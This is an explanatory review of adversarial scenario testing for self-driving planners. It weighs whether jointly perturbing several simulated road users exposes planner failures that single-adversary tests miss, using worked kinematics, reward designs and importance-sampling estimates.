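# Joint adversarial attacks on driving planners: whether perturbing several road users at once finds failures that single-actor tests miss

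## How driving planners are tested with adversarial traffic

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed. Developers test planners in simulation before using them on roads, because serious crashes are rare and staging them is dangerous. Replaying recorded traffic is a limited test because most recorded driving is uneventful, and a planner can pass thousands of scenes without meeting an emergency. In adversarial testing, the tester takes an ordinary scene and alters how other road users move until the car under test, called the ego vehicle, crashes or drives badly. The other road users are called actors. Those whose behaviour the tester alters are adversaries, and the rest are bystanders.

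Some tests alter one actor (a single-actor attack) and others alter several towards one goal (a joint attack). One view is that the extra adversaries reveal new failures, because one vehicle can hide a pedestrian while another closes the lane the ego vehicle would have escaped into. A second view is that one or a few well-chosen adversaries reveal nearly every failure worth finding, and that adding more mostly makes the search harder and the traffic stranger. A third view is that the number of adversaries doesn't matter, and that a failure should count only if a good driver could have avoided it.

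### The software under test

Driving software has three jobs. Perception locates the objects around the car using cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go, and planning decides how the ego vehicle responds. In a modular system, separate components do these jobs in sequence. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) note in *AdvSim* that teams develop these components separately and that errors compound on their way to the planner. An end-to-end system instead uses one network trained to turn sensor data into a driving decision. Some end-to-end designs also output detections and forecasts along the way so that engineers can inspect them.

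Many tests give the planner the true position of every actor, so no vehicle can hide another, and the search cannot find joint attacks that depend on this. Wang and colleagues recompute the lidar data after every change. They erase the laser points from the actor's old position, fill the gap with background, add points at the new position and delete any points the actor now blocks from the sensor. In one of their scenes they altered only a bus, and the ego vehicle hit a pedestrian crossing nearby.

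### Scenarios, open loops and closed loops

Ding's *Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy* (2023) describes a scenario as a set of static and moving objects, plus a task and measures of success. Testers can draw scenarios from recorded data, build them from traffic rules and physical knowledge, or produce them by attacking the system. Ding adds that some scenarios have no solution, and that the aim is to find the boundary between solvable and unsolvable ones.

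Much planner research uses nuPlan, a dataset and simulator. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset's 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, sorted into 73 scenario types. Some types include many vehicles that a joint attack could perturb. In "near multiple vehicles", for example, the ego vehicle travels faster than 6 metres per second with more than six moving vehicles within 8 metres.

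In an open-loop test, the planner outputs one plan and the scene does not react to it. Wang and colleagues, for example, give the system one second of lidar data, take its five-second plan, and play it out alongside the actors' trajectories to check for overlaps. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives step by step, and each action changes the input it receives next. Mistakes can build up, but the planner also has chances to recover.

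A planner can do well in open-loop tests and badly in closed-loop tests, or the reverse. In the 2024 nuPlan results, a learned planner named UrbanDriver scored 0.90 out of 1 in the open-loop test, which measured closeness to the human driver's path, and 0.67 to 0.68 in closed loop. A simple rule-based planner that keeps its distance from the car ahead scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 to 0.76 in closed loop. Closed-loop scores have since risen, and *CaRL* (2025) reports a learned planner that scores above 93 out of 100, ahead of the strong rule-based planner PDM-Closed.

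Even in closed-loop tests, the other actors don't always react. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, they repeat their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. In its reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded paths in both modes.

### The attack as a search

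Let $x(\tau)$ be the scene after the tester has given one actor the trajectory $\tau$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the plan that the system outputs for scene $x$. A single-actor attack is then a search for

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\;L\big(\pi(x(\tau)),\,x(\tau)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of trajectories that the tester allows and $L$ is a loss that grows as the ego vehicle does worse. In the version by Wang and colleagues, $L$ can combine the plan's distance from the human driver's recorded path, a cost for collisions, and costs for lane violations and harsh manoeuvres. Their set $\mathcal{T}$ contains only trajectories that a car could physically drive and that avoid both the other actors and the path the human driver originally took. The human's path therefore stays free of collisions, so at least one safe course exists in every scene they generate.

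A joint attack is the same search over $m$ trajectories at once:

$$(\tau_1^{*},\dots,\tau_m^{*})=\arg\max_{\tau_i\in\mathcal{T}_i}\;L\big(\pi(x(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m)),\,x(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad d(\tau_i,\tau_j)>0\quad\text{for all } i\neq j$$

Here $d$ is the smallest gap between two adversaries at any moment. This constraint makes each adversary's options depend on the others, because one may be unable to swerve into a space that another occupies. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) enforces it strictly, counting a search as failed if any adversary hits another or leaves the road.

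If the tester's constraints let actors keep their recorded trajectories, every single-actor attack is also a joint attack in which the other adversaries change nothing. An exhaustive joint search could therefore never end with a lower loss than an exhaustive single-actor search. But no tester searches exhaustively, and with a fixed number of attempts, a joint search can easily do worse because the search space grows quickly with each added adversary. Hanselmann and colleagues simulate 20 seconds in 80 steps and choose a steering and an acceleration value at each, which makes 160 numbers for one adversary and 640 for four. The tester also has to pick the adversaries. A scene with 20 actors offers 20 single adversaries, 190 pairs and 4,845 groups of four, which is one reason *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) caps the number that may attack.

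### What "multi-agent" can mean

A paper whose abstract says "multi-agent" may not test a joint attack, because the term often means only that many actors are present. *CCFM* (2026) puts many vehicles in its scenes but picks one to collide with the ego vehicle, while the others only respond to traffic. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes "complex multi-agent interactions" but also uses one adversary per scene.

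A tester can also alter several actors without making them attack together. Hanselmann and colleagues alter up to four, but their loss pulls only the adversary closest to the ego vehicle towards it. They chose this to discourage scenes in which several cars leave their course to ram the same target. The other adversaries only have to stay on the road and avoid each other.

A joint attack also needs a shared goal. In an early example, *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained several adversaries together to make a rule-based driver fail. The agents in "multi-agent testing" are sometimes cooperating pieces of testing software rather than road users, as in CREAD, the framework that Gu, Koufos and colleagues presented in July 2026 in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving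 Systems*.

### Scripted and reactive adversaries

The formulas above give each adversary a fixed trajectory. Such an adversary is scripted, meaning that once the search ends, it drives the same path whatever the ego vehicle does. Hanselmann and colleagues let the ego vehicle react during the search and then freeze the adversaries' trajectories. Their retraining experiment shows the drawback of freezing them. They took attacks that had made a planner crash every time and trained the planner further on ordinary traffic only. Its collision rate on those attacks fell from 100% to 57%. The extra training included no dangerous scenes, so much of the drop probably came from small changes in driving style that put the ego vehicle somewhere else when the adversary arrived.

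A reactive adversary chooses its next move from the current state of the scene, so it keeps targeting the ego vehicle even if the timing changes. However, it can end up simply chasing the ego vehicle. Pal and colleagues simulated four kinds of road user together: the ego vehicle, one adversary that replans at every step, background cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and pedestrians and other non-vehicles that replay their recorded motion. They found that aiming the adversary at the ego vehicle's current position tended to cause abrupt collisions that left the planner little chance to respond, so they aimed it at the position the ego vehicle would reach a little later.

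### Four ways to search

Black-box search uses only the planner's output. A program proposes a trajectory, runs the planner and uses the recorded losses to choose the next proposal. Wang and colleagues compared several such methods on P3, an end-to-end planner of that time, which collided in 8.5% of the unaltered scenes. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model of the loss and tries the most promising point next, raised the collision rate to 28.5% with 75 queries. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies its best attempts, reached 23.3% with 1,600 queries. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of Bayesian optimisation to the small search space. A joint attack loses that advantage because its search space is larger.

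Gradients make a larger search space manageable. Hanselmann and colleagues move each adversary with a bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as one steered front wheel and one fixed rear wheel. The model is differentiable, so they can calculate how a small change in steering now would alter the distance to the ego vehicle seconds later, and adjust all the steering and acceleration values at once. The change would also alter the planner's reaction, but they leave that effect out of the gradient because it is slow to compute. With equal computing time, they found collisions on 82.5% of routes this way, against 75.8% with the full gradient and 68.3% with the best black-box method. Leaving the effect out also lets them attack planners that run on camera images, where the simulator's graphics engine provides no gradient.

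Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, where the other two methods produce a path. The adversary can therefore react to the planner during a test. It learns over many simulated episodes, receiving a reward whenever the planner fails. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers training for one adversary and for several. The trained adversary can then be used to train the ego vehicle. In *PCASim*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) freeze the adversary and train the ego vehicle to evade it. Training several adversaries is harder because a crash yields a single reward, and the algorithm has to work out which of them contributed to the crash.

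Guided sampling starts from a learned traffic model, which is a model trained on recorded driving to predict or generate how actors move. Many recent versions are diffusion models. These begin with random noise and remove it in steps until realistic trajectories remain, and the tester nudges the steps towards danger. Pal and colleagues write the target as

$$p(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

where $x$ now stands for a set of trajectories, $q(x)$ is their probability in ordinary traffic, $E(x)$ is low for the behaviour that the tester wants (a cut-in, say, or sudden braking) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the nudge. At $\beta=0$ the model generates ordinary traffic. As $\beta$ rises the traffic becomes more dangerous and less like anything in the recordings, and *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that overly strong guidance often yields implausible behaviour. Speed was a second objection.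 *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) judged diffusion too slow for training a planner against fresh attacks in closed loop. Seven months later *Evaluation as Evolution* did build such a training loop on a diffusion model, with a selected group of adversaries in each scene.

### Measuring failure

The collision rate is the share of test scenes in which the ego vehicle hits something. It depends heavily on the period over which collisions are counted. On unaltered scenes, Wang and colleagues measured a rate of 0.8% for the P3 planner over three seconds and 8.5% over five. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same planner.

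Time-to-collision, which is used to catch near misses, is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and heading. For example, a car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time-to-collision of two seconds. nuPlan scores this metric as a pass or a fail, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives the threshold as 0.95 seconds.

The composite nuPlan score folds these measures and several others into one number per scene:

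$$\text{score}=M_{\text{collision}}\,M_{\text{road}}\,M_{\text{direction}}\,M_{\text{progress}}\times\frac{5T+5P+4S+2C}{16}$$

The fraction is a weighted average of time-to-collision ($T$), progress along the route relative to the human driver ($P$), respect for speed limits ($S$) and comfort ($C$), each between 0 and 1. The four multipliers set the score to zero if the planner has an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 metres into oncoming traffic, or makes less than a fifth of the human driver's progress. Papers usually multiply the score by 100 and average it over all scenes.

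The average score can fall for very different reasons. A planner that fails only the time-to-collision check scores 69 without hitting anyone, and one that waits behind a blockade loses points for lack of progress. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a newer version of the benchmark, therefore also reports the share of scenes with a score above zero.

Karnchanachari and colleagues penalise the planner only for at-fault collisions. These exclude cases where another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind or while it is stationary, so an adversary gains nothing by simply ramming it. But they include collisions with a vehicle in front, so an adversary that cuts in and brakes hard can give the planner a score of zero even when no driver could have stopped in time.

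## The case that joint attacks find failures one actor cannot cause

A driver in an emergency usually has several ways out, such as braking or swerving to either side, and one other road user rarely blocks them all. Let $R$ be the set of manoeuvres that would keep the ego vehicle safe if nobody blocked them, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the manoeuvres that two actors rule out. The two actors trap the ego vehicle together, although neither could do it alone, when

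$$R\subseteq A_1\cup A_2,\qquad R\not\subseteq A_1,\qquad R\not\subseteq A_2$$

A tester who alters only one of the two road users cannot find this failure unless the recorded traffic happens to put the other in the right place. Such traps are geometrically possible, but experiments are needed to show how often planners fall into them and whether the planner could have avoided them.

In *An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a single car can attack in only a limited number of ways, while several cars can gradually reduce the ego vehicle's driving space. They also consider joint attacks more realistic, because none of the cars has to aim at the ego vehicle. A car that helps to close a gap may only be keeping pace in the next lane.

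The claim that joint attacks find failures one actor cannot cause depends on the adversaries doing different jobs, so it is narrower than the claim that more attackers cause more crashes. *LLM-attacker* (2025) describes a method that controls several adversaries and picks the trajectories most likely to produce a collision, but assumes that the adversaries' future movements are independent of one another. Such a search can put three cars on a collision course without any of them helping another.

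### How actors combine

The most direct way to combine several road users in an attack is to have them block the escape routes of the vehicle under test. In *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Klischat and Althoff (2019) generated difficult scenes by minimising the vehicle's solution space, the range of workable paths left to it. Related methods edit the surrounding traffic to shrink the area the vehicle can still reach. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that difficulty defined this way does not depend on any particular planner.

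Wu and colleagues turned the same idea into a reward for their adversaries:

$$r_{\text{coop}}=r_{\text{left}}+r_{\text{right}}+r_{\text{front}}$$

The front term grows as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks. The left and right terms grow as the nearest car in the neighbouring lane draws level with the ego vehicle, where it blocks a lane change. Only cars within 22.5 metres ahead or behind, and within two lanes to either side, earn this reward. They lose reward if they change into a lane where another vehicle is within 10 metres, which discourages them from swerving into the ego vehicle. Nie and colleagues illustrate a related attack, in which two adversaries restrict the planner by blocking it at low speed.

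Actors can also hide one another. A van that stops at the kerb may leave every lane open and still cause a crash, because the planner detects a pedestrian behind it too late. At 15 m/s, the car travels 7.5 metres for each half-second the pedestrian stays hidden. Testing for this requires simulated sensor data, as in AdvSim.

Third, a joint attack can make the planner predict several changes at once. If each nearby car may continue, brake or change lanes, one car has 3 possible futures and three cars have 27 combined. A planner that handles each car separately can choose a response that suits one car but conflicts with what another does next. *MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) reports a run in which one car had stopped ahead of the ego vehicle, a second was overtaking it quickly and a third was accelerating towards it from behind. The ego vehicle drove straight off the road. In another run,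 one car cut in from the left while a second was already ahead, and the ego vehicle reversed.

Finally, one actor's move can make another actor dangerous. In another run from Liang and Zheng, one car had stopped in its lane, and the car behind it changed lanes to get past, hit a third car and came to rest. The ego vehicle started to steer around the wreck too late and hit the second car, but it never touched the stopped car that had started the chain.

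### A worked example

An invented example shows how closing an escape route can turn a near miss into a crash. The ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its path 20 metres ahead. The planner takes 0.3 seconds to react. It can then brake at 7 m/s², or accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² until it has moved the 2 metres it needs to pass the pedestrian. At speed $v$, the two manoeuvres use up these lengths of road:

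$$d_{\text{brake}}=0.3\,v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 7}\qquad\qquad d_{\text{swerve}}=v\left(0.3+\sqrt{\frac{2\times 2}{5}}\right)$$

At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 20.6 metres to brake, which is slightly too far to avoid hitting the pedestrian. It needs only 17.9 metres to swerve, so the pedestrian alone does not cause a crash. A second car in the lane beside the ego vehicle is also harmless on its own, but when both are present, the car blocks the swerve and the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian.

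The planner could have avoided the crash by slowing to 13 m/s when it saw the gap beside it close. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have brought it to that speed in one second, and it could then have stopped in 16 metres. Supporters of joint attacks value this kind of failure because the planner made its mistake before the emergency, when it lost its escape route and kept its speed. A test with only the pedestrian would never reveal the mistake, since the planner could always swerve. A critic could reply that few good drivers slow down just because another car has drawn level with them.

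In this example, the second car matters only if the pedestrian appears between 17.9 and 20.6 metres ahead, a range of 2.7 metres. At shorter distances the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian with or without the second car, and at longer distances it can brake in time. Below about 12.5 m/s the range disappears, because braking then takes less road than swerving. At 25 m/s it extends from 29.9 to 52.1 metres. By this arithmetic, tests on fast roads should find far more failures of this kind than tests on slow city streets.

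This simplified example assumes that the brakes and tyres deliver their full force immediately, that the ego vehicle either brakes or swerves but not both, and that the pedestrian stands still after stepping out. After swerving 2 metres, the ego vehicle is still moving sideways at 4.5 m/s and needs another 2 metres to straighten up, so the swerve takes roughly the whole neighbouring lane. The crash is also mild, because full braking slows the ego vehicle to just under 3 m/s, or about 10 km/h, by the time it reaches the pedestrian.

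### Training adversaries to work together

In 2019 Wachi decided which adversaries to reward for a crash by replaying the scene with some of them removed. The algorithm first replays the scene with each adversary alone, and any that still makes the driver fail is a class 1 contributor. It then replays the scene with pairs of the remaining adversaries. Any two that cause the failure only together are class 2 contributors, so this step directly tests for the kind of failure that joint attacks are supposed to find.

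Wachi's algorithm gives the biggest contributor a total reward of 1, spread over the episode so that more goes to moments when that car was close to the ego vehicle. Other contributors receive a share that depends on their own closeness, multiplied by 0.9 for class 2. Cars that did not contribute receive nothing. Wu and colleagues instead split the cooperative reward evenly among all the cars near the ego vehicle. This is simpler and needs no repeated runs, but a car can collect reward for a squeeze it did not contribute to.

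Wachi trained the adversaries with MADDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for several agents. Each adversary acts on its own observations. During training, however, a second network judges its actions using the observations and actions of every car, including the driver under test. This helps because an adversary learning alone would see its partners' changing habits as unexplained changes in the world. Each adversary also has a personal reward, which it loses by leaving the centre of the road or arriving late:

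$$r_i=\hat r_i+\alpha\,\bar r_i$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the personal reward, $\bar r_i$ is the share of the reward for making the driver fail, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Without the personal term, the adversaries rammed the driver. Because failures are rare at first, Wachi also stored failed and successful episodes separately and drew a fixed proportion of training examples from each.

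The driver under test was a simple rule-based program that followed a set path along a two-lane, one-way coastal road and kept its distance from the nearest car. It failed if it had an accident or reached its destination very late. In 1,000 test episodes, it failed 78.1% of the time against one trained adversary and 84.5% against two. The adversaries failed in only 2.8% to 3.4% of episodes. In a simpler simulation with moving dots, the failure rate was 95.6% with one adversary and 99.2% with three.

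These figures give limited support to the case for joint attacks. One adversary already made the driver fail in most episodes, which left little room for a second to add anything. The increase of 6.4 points also does not show how many failures required both cars. The training procedure sorts contributors into the classes needed for that count, but Wachi did not publish the number of class 2 failures. The paper's only picture of a driving failure shows a single adversary making the driver hit a rock.

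### Surrounding the ego vehicle

Liang and Zheng gave their adversaries a more specific goal, which was to surround the ego vehicle. They used three adversaries by default and trained them with the same algorithm as Wachi, in a simplified world without roads that took only about 15 minutes of training. The reward starts by drawing the adversaries towards the ego vehicle. It then uses a piece of geometry to check whether they have enclosed it. Let $S$ be the area of the triangle with the three adversaries at its corners, and let $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ be the areas of the triangles formed by the ego vehicle and each pair of adversaries. Then

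$$S_1+S_2+S_3=S$$

if the ego vehicle is inside the large triangle, and the sum is greater than $S$ if it is outside. The adversaries earn more as the difference shrinks, and they receive a bonus of 10 when they have enclosed the ego vehicle at close range. During training, the ego vehicle earns a reward for getting away.

In the real test, the trained network only brings the adversaries into position. Rules translate its output into ordinary manoeuvres: accelerating, decelerating, braking or changing lanes. When an adversary gets close enough, a script modelled on common pre-crash situations takes over. For example, a car diagonally ahead moves into the ego vehicle's lane and then brakes, slows down or changes lanes again, with equal probability. A car behind pulls out and accelerates until it is diagonally ahead.

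Under another rule, the surrounding cars must avoid colliding with anyone. An adversary that comes too close to another vehicle must brake, but its momentum may still carry it into a crash. Liang and Zheng accept this because real drivers cannot stop instantly either. The chain described above began with a collision between two adversaries, and in another run the ego vehicle crashed while trying to pass two adversaries that had hit each other. KING's stricter rule would have rejected both runs.

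The headline result is a violation rate up to 136.2% higher than the best existing method's. Despite its name, the "single-agent RL" baseline controlled the same number of cars as the new method, each with its own policy and no communication between them. The result therefore measures the value of coordination, not the value of adding adversaries. The table gives the share of runs with a safety violation on four-lane roads, where the ego vehicle used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that can also steer around obstacles.

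| Road | Coordinated adversaries | Independent adversaries | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-intersection | 11.1% | 4.7% | 136% |
| Roundabout | 10.3% | 5.1% | 102% |
| Straight | 10.1% | 5.2% | 94% |
| Circular | 14.9% | 7.8% | 91% |
| Mixed | 13.0% | 7.9% | 65% |
| Intersection | 9.3% | 8.2% | 13% |
| Merge | 11.1% | 11.0% | 1% |

Averaged over the seven roads, the coordinated cars caused violations in 11.4% of runs and the independent cars in 7.1%, an increase of about 60%. Coordination added almost nothing at merges, where the road narrows and pushes the cars together. Even randomly driven cars caused violations in 5.4% of runs there.

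Two features of the experiment probably favour the coordinated cars. First, Liang and Zheng count a crash as a violation only if at least two surrounding cars were close to the ego vehicle and contributed to it. A crash caused by one well-aimed car would not count, while the encirclement reward trains the adversaries to produce the situation that the definition requires. Second, the independent cars used the same translation into ordinary manoeuvres, but the description of the baseline does not mention the close-range scripts, so some of the gain may come from those scripted cut-ins.

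The effect of road width fits the idea of closed escape routes better. On straight roads, the rule-based driver's violation rate fell from 21.1% with two lanes to 15.1% with three and 10.1% with four. At roundabouts it fell from 35.0% to 10.3%. Three cars can easily fill a two-lane road, but they tend to leave a gap on a four-lane road. Extra lanes also thin out the traffic, and Liang and Zheng attribute the fall to this. Their impression from selected recordings was that the systems could generally respond to one car's movements but failed when several cars interacted. They did not run the test with one adversary.

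### One threat and several helpers

A different approach begins with one dangerous actor and then brings in others to help it. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a two-stage system called ScenGE. In the first stage, a language model receives a description of an ordinary scene, such as a car driving through a junction, and proposes one threat. To keep the proposal realistic, the system gives the model relevant entries from a library of 27 driving regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 common pre-crash situations. The model specifies the adversary's type, position and behaviour, along with the road and the state of the traffic lights. A template turns this into a scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

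In the second stage, ScenGE adds ten background cars, records how they would normally drive, and scores how strongly each one's path relates to those of the ego vehicle and the main adversary. It then alters the four highest-scoring cars, a number that did better than two or six. For each helper it changes 60% of the trajectory, centred on the moment of greatest influence. In simplified notation, the search tries to make the following cost small:

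$$0.3\,\lVert\tau_i-\tau_{\text{ego}}\rVert+0.2\,d_{\perp}(\tau_i)+0.5\,\lVert\Delta^2\tau_i\rVert^2$$

The first term brings helper $i$ close to the ego vehicle, where it takes up space. The second moves the helper to where it blocks the view, by lowering $d_{\perp}$, the helper's distance from the line of sight between the ego vehicle and the main adversary. The third penalises abrupt changes of motion. The helpers are scripted during the test. In one scene, a pedestrian steps out while one helper blocks the view and another occupies the neighbouring lane, much as in the worked example.

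Liu and colleagues tested 800 scenes on three small driving policies trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3, which date from 2017 and 2018. ScenGE's average collision rate was 0.820. The 31.96% gain reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between this rate and the average of five earlier methods. Four of the five had rates between 0.401 and 0.493. The best, ChatScene, reached 0.751, so ScenGE's gain over it was 6.9 percentage points. ScenGE beat ChatScene by 17.7 points in lane-changing scenes, where a blocked lane should matter most, and by 12.7 in unprotected left turns. It did slightly worse than ChatScene when the ego vehicle was passing another vehicle and when an actor ran a red light.

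Even the 6.9 points do not measure the helpers' contribution, because ChatScene also produces its main threat differently. Removing terms from the cost function gives some indication of that contribution. The collision rate fell from 82.0% to 79.4% without the term that blocks the view, and to 78.6% without the term that brings the helpers close. Both mechanisms seem to contribute, but only about three points each. Liu and colleagues do not give a collision rate for the main adversary without any helpers against these three drivers.

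Their closest test of the helpers uses LMDrive, a vision-language model that drives from camera and lidar data. Its driving score rises with the share of the route completed and falls with collisions and other infractions.

| LMDrive | No adversary | One adversary | One adversary and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 87.7 ± 2.4 | 83.7 ± 4.7 | 80.4 ± 5.5 |
| Route completed (%) | 92.2 | 92.9 | 89.9 |
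| Infraction score (1 = none) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The score falls at each step, which fits the case for joint attacks. But the helpers lowered it by only 3.3 points, less than the spread of either result, so the difference could be due to chance. The other two rows show that the first adversary caused most of the added infractions. The helpers mainly kept LMDrive from completing as much of its route, and getting stuck in traffic is a different weakness from hitting a hidden pedestrian.

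Liu and colleagues also showed that a driver trained on similar scenes can avoid most of these crashes. They trained the SAC policy on scenes from eight of the ten routes and tested it on the other two, where its collision rate was 3.1%, compared with 4.3% after training on ChatScene's scenes. However, a policy can also lower its collision rate by driving more timidly.

The same team tested two of the scenes on a closed road, running each 15 times with a real automated vehicle whose make they kept confidential. In one, a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 runs. In the other, the vehicle turned left across the path of an accelerating scooter and failed to change course in 9 runs. It failed this often even though speed limits and other precautions made the scenes easier. The trials show that the simulated dangers can trouble a real vehicle,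 but not that the failures required several actors, because the team never ran the pedestrian without the obstruction or the scooter without the surrounding traffic. When Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) published the work at the AAAI conference, the abstract no longer mentioned the road trials or a survey in which licensed drivers had rated the scenes.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2026) divides the roles more strictly. A language model selects one primary adversary, the only car allowed to hit the ego vehicle, and up to two support cars. A support car may block a lane or press from behind, but the system rejects any scene in which it touches the ego vehicle. This makes each crash easier to explain, since the tester knows which car caused it and what the others were doing.

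Wang, Xiong and colleagues checked whether the roles mattered by testing a version without the language model's guidance but with the same limit of three adversaries. It produced crashes in 93.0% of scenes, and 43.6% of scenes had collisions involving several cars. Assigning roles eliminated these pile-ups but did not increase the crash rate, which was 92.6%. The ego vehicle in this test replayed a recorded path and could not brake or swerve, so closing its escape route could not have had any effect. Against three controllers that could react, the first attempt succeeded in 39.0% to 47.4% of scenes, and up to five rounds of corrections raised this to between 51.8% and 55.4%. The researchers did not test the primary adversary without its support cars, so it may have caused most of those crashes by itself.

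## The case for one or a few well-chosen adversaries

Supporters of small attacks argue that crashes usually happen when one road user does something dangerous at one moment while everyone nearby drives normally. They conclude that a test should alter that road user at that moment and leave the rest of the traffic natural. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) gives the most developed version of this argument. It cites US records for 2018, in which about 91.5% of fatal injuries in traffic crashes came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

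That figure is weaker support than it looks, because it counts the vehicles in a crash and not the road users who helped cause it. A van that hid a pedestrian, or a car that stopped the driver from changing lanes, may not be counted if nothing touched it.

The other argument is statistical. Developers want to know how often a planner would crash on real roads, as well as how it can crash. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the difficulty of measuring this to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of variables in traffic. Adversaries make crashes common in tests, so the tester must correct for the altered behavior before using the test crash rate to estimate the real one, and this correction works best when the tester has altered very little.

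### Choosing the vehicle and the moment

Feng, Yan and colleagues began with the naturalistic driving environment, a model of ordinary highway traffic built from recorded driving in Michigan. Every second, each simulated car picks one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². It picks each action as often as real drivers did in similar situations. They then added adversaries to create the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, or NADE.

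Each second, a program scores every action open to every nearby car. The score, called criticality, multiplies how often real drivers take the action by the chance that it leads to a crash:

$$V(u_i\mid s)=P(u_i\mid s)\times P(A_i\mid s,u_i)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the traffic, $u_i$ is an action by car $i$, and $A_i$ is a crash between car $i$ and the ego vehicle. A swerve that no real driver would make scores zero, and so does a common but harmless move. The program adds up the scores of each car's actions into a total, $C_i$. The car with the highest total becomes the adversary for that second if its total exceeds a threshold, which can be zero. Otherwise every car drives normally.

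The tester can't see inside the planner, so the program estimates the chance of a crash using a surrogate driver whose behaviour is known. Feng, Yan and colleagues built theirs from the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, a standard model of lane changing. They used reinforcement learning to learn which accelerations eventually lead to a crash when one car follows another. For other situations, the program predicts each car's next move and looks up the danger of the resulting car-following situation.

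The adversary doesn't attack every time. It draws its action from a mixture of ordinary and dangerous driving:

$$q(u\mid s)=\varepsilon\,P(u\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u\mid s)}{C}$$

The adversarial car drives normally with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise chooses among the dangerous actions in proportion to their criticality. In an invented example, a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in during the next second, and half of such cut-ins would cause a crash. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of braking hard, which would cause a crash 2% of the time. Multiplying each action's probability by its crash risk gives criticalities of 0.0005 and 0.0002. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversarial car cuts in 36% of the time and brakes hard 15% of the time.

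In the highway simulations, the program altered only five to seven manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those made by cars near the ego vehicle.

### From staged crashes to a real crash rate

The correction is called importance sampling. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely the adversary's actions were in ordinary traffic compared with the test. After $n$ tests, the estimated crash rate is

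$$P(A)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}_A(x_i)\,W(x_i),\qquad W(x_i)=\prod_{k\in T_i}\frac{P(u_c(k)\mid s(k))}{q(u_c(k)\mid s(k))}$$

where $\mathbb{1}_A(x_i)$ is 1 if test $i$ ended in a crash and 0 if not, $T_i$ is the set of moments when the program chose an adversary, and $u_c(k)$ is what the adversary did at moment $k$. In the invented example, a cut-in has a weight of 0.0028, so 1,000 crashes after such cut-ins count as 2.8. A harmless action has a weight of 2, because the test makes it half as common as it is in traffic.

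Every action possible in ordinary traffic remains possible in the test, because $\varepsilon$ is above zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for the simulated traffic. It applies to real roads only to the extent that the traffic model is realistic.

Feng, Yan and colleagues tried the method on a rule-based driver and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 metres, and they ran tests until the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimated crash rate. Ordinary traffic needed about 500 times as many tests as NADE for the rule-based driver and about 6,000 times as many for the learned one. These savings are uncertain, because when the team repeated the experiment with three values of $\varepsilon$, the average saving ranged from about 240 to 390 times for the rule-based driver and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the learned one.

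### How extra adversaries change the weights

With several adversaries acting independently, the weights multiply:

$$W=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{P(u_i\mid s)}{q(u_i\mid s)}$$

If the test makes a dangerous action 50 times more likely than in real traffic, a crash caused by one adversary has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. The weight falls to 0.0004 if two adversaries take such an action and to 0.000008 if three do. Multiplying the weights assumes that real drivers act independently given the state of the traffic, which is wrong if one brakes because another did.

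A small weight does no harm by itself. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbb{1}_A W\big]-P(A)^2\Big)$$

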